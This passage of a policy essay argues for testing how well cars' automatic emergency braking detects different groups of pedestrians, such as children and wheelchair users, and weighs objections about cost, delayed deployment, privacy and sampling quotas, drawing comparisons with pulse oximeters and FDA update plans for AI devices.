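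Pedestrians can't read a car's label, and they don't choose which car approaches them. Publishing results could still influence taxi companies and cities that buy fleets, as well as parents who worry about children on their street. But most buyers have little personal stake in how well a car detects a stranger in a wheelchair, so a minimum standard matters more for cars than for oximeters.

Software can also change after a test, while an oximeter usually keeps the calibration it was sold with. An AI device company can ask the FDA to approve certain future updates in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Of the 168 devices that Almarie and colleagues examined, 28 had one. Such a plan should require the company to repeat the subgroup tests with each update. Updates can also sometimes improve cars already on the road, an advantage that oximeters lack.

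### Objections

Testing costs money, and carmakers' trade group already challenged NHTSA's existing AEB standard in a federal appeals court in January 2025. If recruiting and filming each volunteer costs $1,000, the 1,500 volunteers in the plan would cost $1.5 million, or $15 a car for a model that sells 100,000. A large carmaker could afford that, but a similar bill could stop a small company from developing a medical device for a rare disease. A public agency could reduce the cost by building a shared set of labeled scans and testing every company's software on it. For rare diseases, it could accept wider confidence intervals at first and require more data after release.

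Delay is a more serious objection, because a system that protects some people less well can still save many lives. Suppose 1,000 pedestrian crashes happen each year, 950 involving adults and 50 involving children. AEB prevents 27 percent of the adult crashes but only 10 percent of the child crashes, or about 260 in all. If a regulator held the system back for a year until it protected children equally well, those 260 crashes would happen. The improvement would then prevent 8 or 9 more child crashes a year, so it would take about 31 years to make up for the delay.

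This is a good reason not to ban a system merely because it has a gap. It's a weaker reason not to test, since a carmaker can recruit volunteers while it is still developing the car. A regulator could also allow the sale of a system that helps every group and set a deadline for improving the weakest result. But some systems might make some people less safe than before. For example, a system might often miss children while drivers who trust it pay less attention. Delaying such a system could save children's lives, and adults' gains would no longer be reason enough on their own to allow its sale.

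Recording people's skin tone, age or disability creates a privacy risk, especially when the records include images of children. Volunteers can consent to a test, and an independent laboratory can keep their data and publish only totals. Monitoring cars in use is harder because people on the street have not agreed to take part. A carmaker could label only a small sample of recordings, keep the counts and delete the images. It could also limit the labels to broad age groups, which would measure the best-documented gap in detection without recording anyone's race or health.

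The number of people tested in each group determines how precisely the tester can measure that group's risk, which is why the plan has as many wheelchair users as lighter-skinned adults, although far fewer people use wheelchairs. Some people may object to recruiting by skin tone or disability as a quota, but a quota in a test sample doesn't give anyone a job, a treatment or a place in line. The overall miss rate should still weight each group by its share of the population, so that oversampling a small group doesn't distort it. A more practical worry is that companies will fill a quota with people who are easy to detect, such as tall ten-year-olds, so the rules should also specify the range of heights and skin tones within each group.
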